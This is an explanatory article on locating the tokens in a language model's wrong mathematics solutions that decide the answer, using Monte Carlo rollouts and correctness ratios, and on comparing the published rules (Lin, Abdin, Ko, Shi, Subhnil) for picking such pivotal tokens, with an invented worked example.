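# Estimating how much each token in a wrong reasoning trajectory determines the final answer, using Monte Carlo rollouts

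## What does it mean to restart a wrong solution from the middle?

A language model, a computer program that continues a text, can work through a mathematics question step by step, but it sometimes reaches a wrong answer. To find out where such a solution failed, researchers cut it off partway, let the model continue from the cut many times, and count how many continuations end in the correct answer. If half of them succeed when the cut comes after the tenth word and none succeed when it comes after the eleventh, researchers suspect the eleventh word. They have applied this procedure to whole reasoning steps since 2023 and to single tokens (words or parts of words) since late 2024. Most of the token-level evidence comes from mathematics problems and from open models (which anyone can download) of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by the standards of 2026.

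### One token at a time

Language models produce text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and this repeats until the text ends. When a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, researchers call the reasoning a chain of thought. A trajectory is one complete reasoning text, from its first token to its final answer.

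Because every token becomes part of the text that the model continues, an early choice can determine a later one. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the current British head of state. A model that has written "The current year is 2021" will tend to answer Queen Elizabeth, while one that has written 2024 will tend to answer King Charles. By the time the model reaches the name, the date has left almost no uncertainty about it.

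The software can pick each token in two ways. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, so the same question yields, in principle, the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a solution that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote to a competition problem. At one position the most probable token was "product" (0.66), but sampling drew "negative" (0.31). The solution was much more likely to succeed after that draw than before it, so the most probable token is not always the most useful one.

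The temperature setting controls how often sampling departs from the greedy choice. GPT-4o ran at temperature 1 in this example, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, so "product" would lead "negative" by about 4.5 to 1 instead of about 2 to 1. Near zero, sampling almost always makes the greedy choice. Another common setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The model and its sampling settings together make up the policy, and changing either can change how often the continuations succeed.

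### Why a second attempt may succeed

Sampling a solution takes many draws, so even a small chance of departing from the greedy token at each draw adds up. If the greedy token has a probability of 0.99 at every position, a sampled solution of 100 tokens will match the greedy one only about 37% of the time. Many of the differences only change the wording, but some lead to a different answer.

Developers have to allow for this when they test models. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, warns that a single test score can include chance variation. It reports three runs of each model on every benchmark, with only the random seed, the number that fixes the draws, changed between runs. Almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point between runs. Many individual answers could still have changed, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

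The variation matters more on a single hard problem. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open model up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, and 56% when it had 250 attempts and only one had to succeed. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, leading models from several providers still failed questions that people find straightforward. The benchmark measures whether a model solves a task consistently across repeated runs and close variants of the question.

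One failure is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. On the competition problem above, GPT-4o had a 0.31 chance of success from the start of the solution, so ten independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 98% of the time.

### Prefixes and rollouts

Restarting from the middle gives a number for every point in the solution, whereas repeated attempts from the beginning give only one for the whole question. The model restarts from a prefix, which is the question plus the trajectory up to and including a given token. A rollout is one completion that the model samples from the prefix and runs to a final answer. Sampling is essential because if the model had written the trajectory greedily and then continued it greedily, every restart would reproduce the same text and the same wrong answer.

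Each prefix has a success probability, the true chance that the policy reaches the correct answer from there. Researchers can't read this probability directly off the model because it depends on all the ways the text could continue, so they estimate it by Monte Carlo, which means running a random process many times and counting the results. The share of rollouts that end correctly is the correctness ratio. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which two of three rollouts reach the right answer, so the ratio is 2/3. Three rollouts give a very rough estimate, and token-level studies use many more. Abdin and colleagues drew 529 after each token of their GPT-4o example.

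The method also needs a way to decide which rollouts are correct. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming, it can run the code against a set of tests. These checks take little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, which is a large part of the method's appeal, but they don't assess the reasoning before the final answer. A rollout that makes two mistakes and reaches the right number by luck counts as correct. The method is also hard to apply where no agreed answer exists.

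### "Owed" and "paid"

The best-known example is a math problem in *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024). Mathilda pays a first installment of $125 on a debt to a friend and still has 75% left to pay. The task is to find the original debt. The $125 is the other 25%, so she owed 125 / 0.25 = $500.

The model's solution began "She owed $125 initially", took 75% of that, and ended with $93.75. The multiplication is correct, but the solution treats the installment as the debt.

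Lin and colleagues restarted the solution just after the word "owed", and no continuation reached the right answer. The three continuations they print differ in wording, and one converts 75% to three quarters first, but all three end at $93.75. When the model wrote "paid" instead of "owed" after the same question and preceding text, it often recognised the $125 as a quarter of the total and arrived at $500.

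Lin and colleagues call "owed" a critical token, based on their own selection rule. Other groups use different rules and names, so "pivotal token" here means any token that counts as decisive under one of these rules.

### Losing the answer and stating a falsehood

The method is meant to locate the point at which the correct answer went out of reach for the model. A teacher marking the same solution would more likely look for the first thing in it that is false. The two can be different places, and the Mathilda example already shows a gap between them, if a narrow one. Nothing is false in "She owed". Mathilda did owe money, and "She owed $500 initially" would have been a true sentence and the right answer. The falsehood arrives only with "$125". Yet the rollouts were already failing one word earlier, because after "owed" this model went on to the wrong sum. (An annotator could reasonably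 mark "owed" as the mistake all the same, since it stands where "paid" belongs.)

Abdin and colleagues note that pivotal tokens "often are not actual mistakes". They describe an equation that a model could solve either by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeded more reliably when it cross-multiplied, so a token that starts the other method can lower the success probability. The drop reflects a weakness of that model, and a model that handles fractions better might not show it.

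A model may also write something false and still reach the right answer, for instance by redoing a sum later in the text. If some rollouts recover this way, the correctness ratio after the error stays above zero. Lin and colleagues found critical tokens both before and after the tokens that people had marked as errors.

Sometimes the place a teacher would mark as the mistake is also where the rollouts shift to a wrong answer. Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a question that required it to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the model wrote the name Mia Sara, an actress with the same birthday but a different birth year. From that token on, nearly all the probability was on the wrong answer.

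Finding the first error is still a separate research problem. *InT* (2026), a study of how to train models on their failed solutions, located the first mistake in each of a collection of wrong trajectories and found that more than 60% of these mistakes came after the fiftieth step. Much of a wrong solution can therefore be sound, and a training method that penalises all of it also penalises good reasoning. Concern about this also led researchers to start using rollouts.

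### From steps to tokens

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. Training one requires a label for every step, and human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human annotators with rollouts. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and had a 7-billion-parameter model complete the solution eight times from each step. For training, they labelled a step good if any of the eight completions reached the correct answer. They labelled about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K.

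Luo and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google, made the search more efficient in June 2024. They split a wrong solution at its midpoint, ran rollouts from there, and continued in the half that had to contain the error, rather than testing every step in turn. They collected over 1.5 million step labels this way without human help. Their procedure treats a prefix as correct if even one rollout from it succeeds, and places the "first error" where the successes stop. This assumes that rollouts stop reaching the right answer at the first mistake. The assumption may be close enough for labelling whole steps in bulk, but the cross-multiplication example suggests that it will not always hold for single tokens.

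In late 2024 three groups applied the idea to individual tokens, apparently without building on one another. Lin and colleagues, who posted their paper in November 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, wanted to identify the tokens that make solutions go wrong so that training could penalise only those tokens. Abdin and colleagues, who built the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 at Microsoft, wanted data for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one text over another. Their December report describes using rollouts to find pairs of single tokens in which one token raises the probability of success and the other lowers it. Bigelow and colleagues, also in December, wanted to measure how a model's uncertainty about its final answer changes as it writes, which cannot be seen by testing the finished answer.

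These purposes shaped what each group counted. Lin and colleagues looked only at wrong trajectories because they meant to penalise them. Abdin and colleagues kept tokens that sharply changed the success probability in either direction because they needed both good and bad examples. Bigelow and colleagues recorded the answer each rollout gave, right or wrong, which let them study story writing too, where no answer is correct. Later work, such as Ko and colleagues' *Cliff Tokens* (2026), has mostly measured correctness on mathematics problems. Ko and colleagues ran 64 rollouts at each position they evaluated, as many as Lin and colleagues ran for each token.

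## How is the correctness ratio computed, and what must it do along a wrong trajectory?

Computing the ratio requires a question with a known answer, a model that sometimes answers it correctly, and one of the model's wrong solutions. The calculation is a count and a division. Because the resulting ratios must obey the rules of probability, some patterns that look like findings about a model would appear along any wrong trajectory.

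### The procedure

1. Sample a trajectory from the model and check that its final answer is wrong.
2. Give the model the question alone and sample N completions, each of which runs to a final answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one, and divide the number of correct completions by N to get the correctness ratio.
4. Give the model the question plus the first token of the trajectory, and again sample, check and divide.
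5. Add the next token of the trajectory and repeat, until the trajectory ends.

N is usually 64 in token-level work. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 completions per cut but divides each trajectory into only about 20 pieces for its statistics, which gives more precise estimates at fewer positions. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko and colleagues) uses exactly one sampled trajectory per problem, unedited, whether or not its answer was right. Picking the most instructive of several wrong solutions would probably give a more dramatic curve than the model typically produces.

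Let V_t be the probability of success after token t, and V_0 the probability from the question alone. V_t is fixed for a given policy, but the ratio varies slightly each time the rollouts are run. The ratio equals V_t on average, and a larger N brings it closer to V_t. Other groups call the same quantity the potential, the correctness score or the value.

The correctness ratio counts only rollouts that reach the correct answer, without distinguishing between wrong answers. Bachmann and colleagues also computed a variant they call stability, which counts the rollouts that reach the trajectory's final answer. In a wrong trajectory, stability must end at 1 and the correctness ratio must end at 0. The two can change at different times, because a model may stop reaching the correct answer early and only later settle on a particular wrong answer.

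### A worked example

Take an invented wrong trajectory of ten tokens, far shorter than a real one, with 64 rollouts at each cut.

| Prefix ends after | Correct rollouts out of 64 | Correctness ratio | Drop at this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question | 40 | 0.625 | |
| token 1 | 41 | 0.641 | −0.016 |
| token 2 | 39 | 0.609 | 0.031 |
| token 3 | 38 | 0.594 | 0.016 |
| token 4 | 14 | 0.219 | 0.375 |
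| token 5 | 15 | 0.234 | −0.016 |
| token 6 | 12 | 0.188 | 0.047 |
| token 7 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.141 |
| token 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 |
| token 9 | 2 | 0.031 | −0.031 |
| token 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |

A negative drop means the correctness ratio rose. The small changes in either direction, such as those over the first three tokens, may just be sampling error.

The ratio in each row describes the whole prefix, which is easy to overlook because Lin and colleagues call it a score for each token. After token 6 the ratio is only 0.188, but it was already 0.234 before that token, so token 6 accounts for little of the low value. A token's own contribution is the ratio before it minus the ratio after it. Abdin and colleagues define a token's effect as a difference of this kind with the sign reversed, so that a helpful token has a positive effect.

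The drops along a wrong trajectory always add up to the ratio at the start. Here they sum to 0.625, of which token 4 accounts for 0.375. If a model rarely solves a question, the total drop is therefore small. In 30 wrong trajectories from Llama-3.2-1B on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, *Cliff Tokens* reports success ratios below 0.05 throughout, so no token could have produced a large drop. Questions that the model almost always solves are also inconvenient, because they yield few wrong trajectories. Abdin and colleagues kept only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8 when they searched for pivotal tokens.

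### The same quantities in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, already had names for V_t and for the change at each token. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Taking an action appends that token to the text, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state. The model receives a reward only when it stops writing, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

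The value of a state is the policy's expected reward from that state. When the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward is the probability of success, so the value is V_t. The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. For a token in the middle of a solution, the advantage is V_t − V_(t-1), the negative of the drop. Token 4 in the example has an estimated advantage of −0.375.

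*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) assigns the end of a text a value of 0, even after a correct answer, because no further reward can come. The correctness ratio of a finished trajectory is instead 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two conventions differ only at the end of a correct trajectory, so they agree for wrong trajectories.

A researcher can restart a language model from any intermediate point in a text by feeding it the prefix, whereas many reinforcement learning settings don't allow a return to an intermediate state. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this during training to estimate values from rollouts, instead of using the usual second network that learns to predict them. To save compute, they calculated one advantage for each reasoning step and gave it to every token in the step. They found that most steps barely changed the model's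 chance of solving the problem.

The estimates can also show when a value network has learned inaccurate values. In an example from *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a solution moves from a correct statement about the case a = 0 to the false claim "The only solution is x=0". This step lowered the success probability estimated from rollouts by 0.992, while the value network predicted a rise of 0.036.

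### An average over the tokens the model might have written

Several facts about V_t follow from its definition and the law of total probability. The examples below treat the ratios in the table as exact success probabilities, but real ratios satisfy the equations only approximately.

Just before the model writes token 4, many tokens are possible. Each has some probability, and each leads to a prefix with its own success probability. A rollout from the shorter prefix must begin with one of these tokens, so V_3 is the average of the success probabilities after all of them, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. If p is the probability of the token in the trajectory, and W is the weighted average success probability after the other tokens, then

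V_(t-1) = p × V_t + (1 − p) × W

Suppose the model gave token 4 a probability of 0.4. Then 0.594 = 0.4 × 0.219 + 0.6 × W, so W, the average success probability across the alternative tokens, is 0.844. Whenever a token lowers the success probability, the average across its alternatives must be higher than the prefix's success probability before the choice.

Bigelow and colleagues use this relation to build their estimates. At each position in a solution, they sample completions after every sufficiently probable next token, including alternatives to the one in the solution. They then combine the outcomes, weighted by the token probabilities. The combined result describes the prefix before the next token is chosen, and the separate outcomes for each token show the effect of choosing it.

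The equation also means that the expected value of V after the next token equals its current value, so V_t has no tendency to rise or fall across all the trajectories that a model samples. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses this property to train a model that scores unfinished answers. Under one form of the training objective, each token's score becomes the expected value of the next score, and hence of the final reward.

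For the invented question, about 625 of every 1,000 sampled trajectories would end correctly, with a final value of 1, and 375 would end wrongly, with a final value of 0. The average final value is 0.625, the same as at the start. A researcher who keeps only the 375 wrong trajectories is therefore selecting the ones whose value falls from 0.625 to 0.

### Why wrong trajectories fall on average

This selection affects individual positions as well as the whole curve. Suppose again that token 4 has probability 0.4 and leads to success 21.9% of the time, while the only other token has probability 0.6 and leads to success 84.4% of the time. Of all the trajectories that reach this position, about 31% contain token 4 and fail, and about 9% contain the other token and fail. So 77% of the wrong trajectories contain token 4, although the model writes it only 40% of the time. The average success probability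 across all trajectories stays at 0.594 at this position, but among the wrong trajectories it falls from 0.594 to 0.363.

Among wrong trajectories, the expected fall in success probability at the next token is the variance of the success probability after that token, divided by the probability of failure before it. Their success probability therefore falls on average wherever the choice of token affects it, even when no single choice has a large effect.

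Bachmann and colleagues proved the counterpart for correct trajectories, along which the expected success probability never falls. Their proof uses Bayes' rule, and swapping "correct" and "wrong" in it gives the result for wrong trajectories. To their surprise, individual curves were much less orderly. On AIME 2024 problems, they called a curve monotone if it never fell by more than 0.1 from one piece of the solution to the next. Only 42% of the correct trajectories from Qwen2.5-7B passed this test, and 17% of those from the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The theorem concerns an average, which can rise steadily while most of the curves in it go up and down, so these results do not contradict it, although Bachmann and colleagues describe them as going against it.

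Bayes' rule gives another way to interpret a drop. Wang and colleagues show in *TPPO* that each token multiplies the odds of success by how often the model writes it at that point in runs that end correctly, divided by how often it does so in runs that end wrongly. Token 4 changes the odds from 38:26 to 14:50, so it is about 5.2 times as common in failing runs as in successful ones. Token 7 changes them from 12:52 to 3:61, so it is about 4.7 times as common in failing runs.

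On this measure tokens 4 and 7 are nearly equal, although the drop at token 4 is more than twice as large. The model's chance of success was already lower before token 7, so it had less room to fall. Both measures are valid, but ranking tokens by drop favours those that appear while the model still has a good chance of success. The odds for token 7 also depend on just three correct rollouts, so a few more or fewer would change them considerably.

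### How far a single token can lower the ratio

A token that the model was almost certain to write cannot change much, because the success probability before it already allows for it. The equation makes this exact. The average success probability after the alternatives, W, cannot exceed 1, so

V_(t-1) − V_t = (1 − p) × (W − V_t), which is at most 1 − p

A token can lower the success probability by at most (1 − p) × (1 − V_t), where p is the probability the model gave the token and V_t is the success probability after it. A token with a probability of 0.99 can therefore lower the success probability by at most 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.6 by at most 0.4, and these limits are tighter if V_t is above 0. For token 4, a drop of 0.375 that ends at 0.219 is possible only if the model gave the token a probability of 0.52 or less.

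Under this limit, an improbable token can cause a large drop, but it may also change nothing, as when the model picks an unusual synonym. In the GPT-4o solution that Abdin and colleagues analyse, many low-probability tokens were not pivotal. However, the token "(a)", which had a probability of 0.12 against 0.88 for "(b)", did lower the chance of success.

The same limit applies to the probability of a longer piece of text, but it isn't very informative there, because the exact wording of almost any sentence is improbable. The fall of 0.992 in the *TPPO* example extends over a whole claim, so the model must have had a probability below 1% of writing exactly that text.

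### Replacing a token that leaves no successes

If the success probability after a token is 0, the equation reduces to V_(t-1) = (1 − p) × W. A researcher can then predict what will happen when the model has to choose a different token at the same position:

success probability with another token = V_(t-1) / (1 − p)

When a token is banned, the model chooses among the remaining tokens in proportion to their usual probabilities. In the example, the ratio falls from 0.047 to 0 at token 8. Banning that token would raise the success probability from 0 to 0.059 if the model had given it a probability of 0.2, to 0.094 if the probability was 0.5, and to 0.469 if it was 0.9.

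In all three cases, the prefix before token 8 has a success probability of about 5%. The rescue looks impressive in the last case because the model had a 90% chance of writing token 8, so nearly all of the remaining chance of success lay with tokens it rarely sampled. Replacing such a token must improve the result whenever success was still possible before it, so an experiment is needed only to measure the size of the improvement.

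### When the equations apply

The results above hold exactly when the following are true:

- All rollouts use the same model, prompt and sampling settings, and p is the token's probability under those settings.
- The model continues from exactly the same tokens as in the trajectory.
- Every rollout runs until the model stops by itself.
- The same check decides whether the trajectory and the rollouts are correct.

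For the curve to have no drift, the same policy must also have sampled the trajectory. If the model wrote the trajectory greedily, or another model wrote it, each V_t still has a clear meaning, but the curve may slope up or down on average. For example, Bachmann and colleagues let the small model Qwen3-0.6B continue solutions begun by the larger GPT-OSS-20B. The curve then describes the small model's chances of answering correctly, and the limit on a drop depends on the probability the small model assigns to the larger model's tokens.

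Sampling settings change p. *Cliff Tokens* used the same settings for each model's trajectories and rollouts, including a top-p of 0.80 for the Qwen3 models, 0.90 for the Llama models and 0.95 for Gemma. With a top-p of 0.80, a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.85 is the only candidate left, so its p becomes 1 and it cannot cause any true drop.

Software can break the requirement about exact tokens without anyone noticing. A trajectory may contain "12" and "5" as separate tokens. If a program converts the prefix to text and tokenizes it again, it may produce the single token "125". The text is the same, but the model receives a different input and may continue differently.

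Length limits alone can make the correctness ratio rise along a trajectory, because later rollouts have less left to write. For AIME problems, Ko and colleagues allowed trajectories of up to 8,192 tokens but rollouts of only 4,096. A rollout from the start of a long solution may therefore run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, while one from near the end has plenty. When every rollout has the same limit, later ones also get more tokens in total, counting the prefix. Bachmann and colleagues addressed this problem by subtracting the prefix length from an overall limit of about 32,000 tokens.

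Ko and colleagues also stopped running rollouts once the ratio had been 0 for 20 tokens in a row. This saves a lot of compute on solutions that never recover, but the curve would miss any later recovery.

These conditions can be used to check published results. Ko and colleagues call a token with a large measured drop a cliff token, and classify it as deterministic if the model gave it a probability above 0.99. Deterministic cliffs make up 47.9% of the cliff tokens from Qwen3-8B and 9.0% of those from Llama-3.2-1B. Yet the smallest drop that can count as a cliff in their study is 0.18, while the true drop at a deterministic token is at most 0.01, and exactly 0 under the top-p settings they report.

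The deterministic cliffs are sampling error if the conditions hold. Otherwise, some of the drops may come from a mismatch between the trajectory and the rollouts. A small piece of evidence suggests that such a mismatch sometimes occurred. Ko and colleagues report six cliff tokens that a model wrote even though it gave another token a probability above 0.99. Sampling with a top-p of 0.95 or less should never have picked them.

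### A token that every wrong trajectory contains

Lin and colleagues looked for critical tokens in 200 wrong trajectories from Llama-3-8B, 100 on MATH problems and 100 on GSM8K problems. A critical token was the first token after which the ratio was 0 and all later ratios stayed below 5%. They found one in every MATH trajectory and in 99 of the GSM8K ones, and wrote that the results "demonstrate the existence of critical tokens".

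Nearly all of this follows from the definitions. After the last token of a finished wrong trajectory, the ratio is 0, because the answer is wrong and the model has nothing left to write. No later ratio exists that could reach 5%. If no earlier token qualifies, the last one does, so the search always finds a token.

The rule would select a token even if the model lost the answer gradually. Suppose the number of correct rollouts along another ten-token trajectory went 40, 36, 32, 28, 24, 20, 16, 12, 8, 4, 0. Every token lowers the ratio by the same 0.0625, so none is more decisive than the rest, but the rule would select token 10 because it comes last. In the main example, the rule selects token 8, which lowered the ratio by 0.047, even though token 4 lowered it by eight times as much.

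An observed ratio of 0 also does not necessarily mean that success has become impossible. If V_8 were truly 0, no continuation could succeed, including those that begin with token 9. But two of the 64 rollouts after token 9 did succeed, so V_8 must have been above 0 even though none of the 64 rollouts after token 8 succeeded. Without a setting such as top-p to rule out improbable tokens, a model always has some chance, however small, of correcting its mistake, so its true success probability would reach 0 only when it could no longer change its answer. The rule locates the point at which success became too rare to appear in 64 rollouts.

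One of the 100 GSM8K trajectories was an exception. Lin and colleagues found a token in it with a ratio of 0, but a later ratio was 5% or more. This is hard to explain, because the last token should have qualified if the trajectory was complete and they tested every token. Perhaps the trajectory hit a length limit before it reached an answer, or perhaps the model could continue after its answer and give a different one.

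The count of 199 out of 200 therefore does not show that single tokens decide wrong answers, because the definitions guarantee that a critical token will appear by the last token. Its position is more informative than its existence. If the ratio reaches 0 early in a long solution and stays there, the model lost its chance of a correct answer early. The size of the drop is also more informative, since a wrong trajectory need not contain a large one. Ko and colleagues required a large drop, and only 358 of their 1,610 trajectories, correct and wrong together, contained a token that met the requirement.

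## Which rule picks the pivotal token?

In the worked example, the number of correct rollouts out of 64 was 40 for the question alone, then 41, 39, 38, 14, 15, 12, 3, 0, 2 and 0 after each of the ten tokens. Published rules for picking the pivotal token give different answers for this series. One picks token 8, two pick token 7 and two pick token 4. The rules that pick token 7 or 8 use the level of the ratio of correct rollouts to find the point after which the model rarely recovers. The rules that pick token 4 use the change in that ratio to find the point where the model lost most of its chance of answering correctly.

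### Rules based on the level of the ratio

Lin and colleagues choose the first token that has a ratio of 0 and is followed only by tokens with ratios below 5%. With 64 rollouts per token, no rollout started right after the chosen token succeeds, and at most three succeed after any later token. Token 7 fails the first condition because three rollouts succeeded after it. Token 8 meets both conditions because its count is 0 and the later counts are 2 and 0.

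The condition on later ratios keeps the rule from choosing a token whose ratio falls to 0 but later rises. If four rollouts had succeeded after token 9 instead of two, the ratio there would have been 6.3%, and the rule would have chosen token 10. Lin and colleagues wanted to find tokens that doom a solution, so they needed to exclude brief dips.

*Finding the Cracks* (Shi, Guo et al., 2026) relaxes both conditions. It calls a token on a wrong trajectory critical if the ratio after it is close to zero, for example below 5%, and later ratios stay below a limit, for example 10%. With 64 rollouts, that allows at most three correct rollouts at the token and at most six at each later token. Token 7 now qualifies, because its count is 3 and the later counts are 0, 2 and 0.

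Shi and colleagues call the earlier criteria ambiguous, but their own version also leaves some choices open. They give both percentages only as examples, and they do not say that the token must be the first to qualify. Tokens 8, 9 and 10 also meet the conditions, so a researcher has to add that requirement to get a single answer. The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. In one of their checks, they tested only the next five to ten tokens, which would miss a later recovery.

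A third rule of this type uses a single limit. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, applied it to whole steps of at least 400 tokens, in solutions that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote to hard mathematics problems. For each step, they take the maximum success rate measured at that step or any later one. This maximum never rises as the solution goes on, and they hold the first step where it is 0.1 or less responsible for the failure. In the worked example, the maximum is 0.188 after token 6 and 0.047 after token 7, so the rule picks token 7.

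Subhnil and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 because they ran at most 16 rollouts per step. One success in 16 is a rate of 0.0625, and two are 0.125, so the limit lets them treat a solution as lost even if one rollout in 16 succeeds by luck. They compare this rule with a stricter one from earlier work, which counts a prefix as lost only if no rollout succeeds, and with one from Setlur and colleagues, which picks the first step with the lowest estimated rate. The Setlur rule rarely picked the same step as the 0.1 rule, because zeros are common with few rollouts and a much higher rate can follow a zero.

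This rule picks no step for most failures on these problems. In more than half of the wrong solutions, the best later rate was 0.1 or less from the question onwards, so no step could have lost the answer. Subhnil and colleagues call these capability gaps, the most common type of failure for both models. In some other wrong solutions, the rate stayed above 0.1 at every point the researchers tested. This can happen because they cut only within the reasoning, and the model writes its answer afterwards.

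### Rules based on the change in the ratio

Abdin and colleagues call a token pivotal if it changes the success probability by at least a fixed gap, which is 0.2 in their GPT-4o illustration. In the worked example, token 4 lowers the ratio by 0.375. The next largest change is 0.141, at token 7, so only token 4 is pivotal with a gap of 0.2. Both tokens would be pivotal with a gap of 0.1.

The rule counts both rises and falls because the training data had to pair good tokens with bad ones. Abdin and colleagues used about 250,000 examples, mostly from multiple-choice questions and mathematics, in the training round built around these pairs. Their Pivotal Token Search finds the tokens by repeatedly splitting the trajectory, so it can miss some, which matters less when building a training set than when explaining one particular failure.

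Ko and colleagues object that a fixed gap takes no account of sampling error. Their rule for a cliff token therefore adds a margin that depends on the ratios:

drop > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE, where SE = √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / N]

Here a is the ratio before the token, b is the ratio after it, and N is the number of rollouts at each point. SE is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the drop. The factor 1.645 comes from a one-sided test, at the 95% level, of whether the true drop is larger than 0.1, not just larger than zero.

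For token 4, a is 0.594 and b is 0.219. Then a(1 − a) is 0.241 and b(1 − b) is 0.171, and their sum divided by 64 is 0.0064. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.080, so the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.080 = 0.232. The drop of 0.375 exceeds it. For token 7, a is 0.188 and b is 0.047, which gives a standard error of 0.055 and a threshold of 0.191. The drop of 0.141 is too small. For token 8, the drop of 0.047 is also below the threshold of 0.143.

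With 64 rollouts, a drop must be at least 0.180 to 0.241 to count as a cliff, depending on where it starts. This means losing at least 12 to 16 successes. The minimum is lowest near the ends of the scale, where ratios vary least, and highest around one half. A fixed gap of 0.2 would require a loss of 13 successes, so the two rules will often agree at this sample size, despite the objection. They differ more at other sizes. With the 529 rollouts that Abdin and colleagues used for their illustration, the minimum drop would be 0.12 to 0.15. With 16 rollouts, it would be about 0.29 to 0.37.

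| Rule | Condition | Choice in the example | Ratio before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Ratio 0, later ratios below 5% | Token 8 | 0.047 → 0 |
| Shi and colleagues | Ratio below 5%, later ratios below 10% | Token 7 (the first to qualify) | 0.188 → 0.047 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Best ratio from here on is at most 0.1 | Token 7 | 0.188 → 0.047 |
| Abdin and colleagues | Change of at least 0.2 in either direction | Token 4 | 0.594 → 0.219 |
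| Ko and colleagues | Drop above 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors | Token 4 | 0.594 → 0.219 |

### What the choice of rule depends on

Suppose a developer wants software to abandon a solution once it is no longer worth finishing. After token 4, 14 of 64 continuations still succeed, so stopping there would throw away a solution with a reasonable chance. After token 7, only three succeed. The decision to stop depends on the level of the ratio, regardless of the size of the last drop.

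Token 8 is a poor choice if the developer wants to know which token caused the failure, because the model had already lost more than 90% of its original chance of a correct answer before writing it. Ko and colleagues make this objection to Lin and colleagues' rule, arguing that it flags a token at which the failure has already happened and doesn't identify the token that triggered it.

The step-level results suggest that this is common in practice. Subhnil and colleagues found that the success rate just before the chosen step was usually already low, although in some solutions it was above 0.25. The chosen steps also came late, at a median of 70% of the way through the solution for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. Together, the low success rates and late positions suggest that the rule often picks the end of a decline, although the late positions alone could mean that the models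 made their mistakes late.

A level rule is still useful when a model loses its chance of a correct answer gradually, because it gives a position for the loss even if no single token caused it. Neither change rule selects a token in the earlier series that fell by 0.0625 at every token. The same could happen when a model writes a wrong name or number over several tokens and each one removes part of the remaining chance.

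Low ratios also have smaller standard errors than drops. The standard error is about 0.026 for a ratio of 3 out of 64, compared with 0.080 for the drop at token 4. The drop's error is larger because it combines the errors of two ratios, both of which are closer to 0.5, where standard errors are largest. A level rule also uses the rest of the trajectory, whereas a change rule uses only the ratios on either side of one token.

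The two approaches can pick the same token if the limit on the level is high enough. Raising Subhnil and colleagues' limit from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the choice in the worked example from token 7 to token 6. Raising it to 0.25 moves the choice to token 4, which the change rules also pick. In their own results, the shares of the failure types changed by less than two percentage points between limits of 0.05 and 0.1, but a limit of 0.15 moved some solutions into the group that had no chance from the start.

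### Trajectories with several cliffs

Change rules can select more than one token in a trajectory, or none, and they can select tokens in trajectories that end correctly. In *Cliff Tokens*, 358 trajectories had a cliff. Of these, 169 (47.2%) had several, and 116 (32.4%) still reached the correct answer.

One of the correct trajectories came from Qwen3-4B on an AIME problem. The success ratio fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one. It then climbed to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Both drops were large enough to count as cliffs, but the model still reached the correct answer.

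The share of trajectories that ended correctly despite a cliff rose with model size, from 23.2% for Llama-3.2-1B to 35.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 27.6% for Qwen3-0.6B to 51.5% for Qwen3-8B. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at correcting themselves. This is plausible, but larger models also solve more of the problems, so one would expect more of their trajectories to end correctly with or without a cliff. The samples are also small, and the figure for Qwen3-8B is based on only 33 trajectories.

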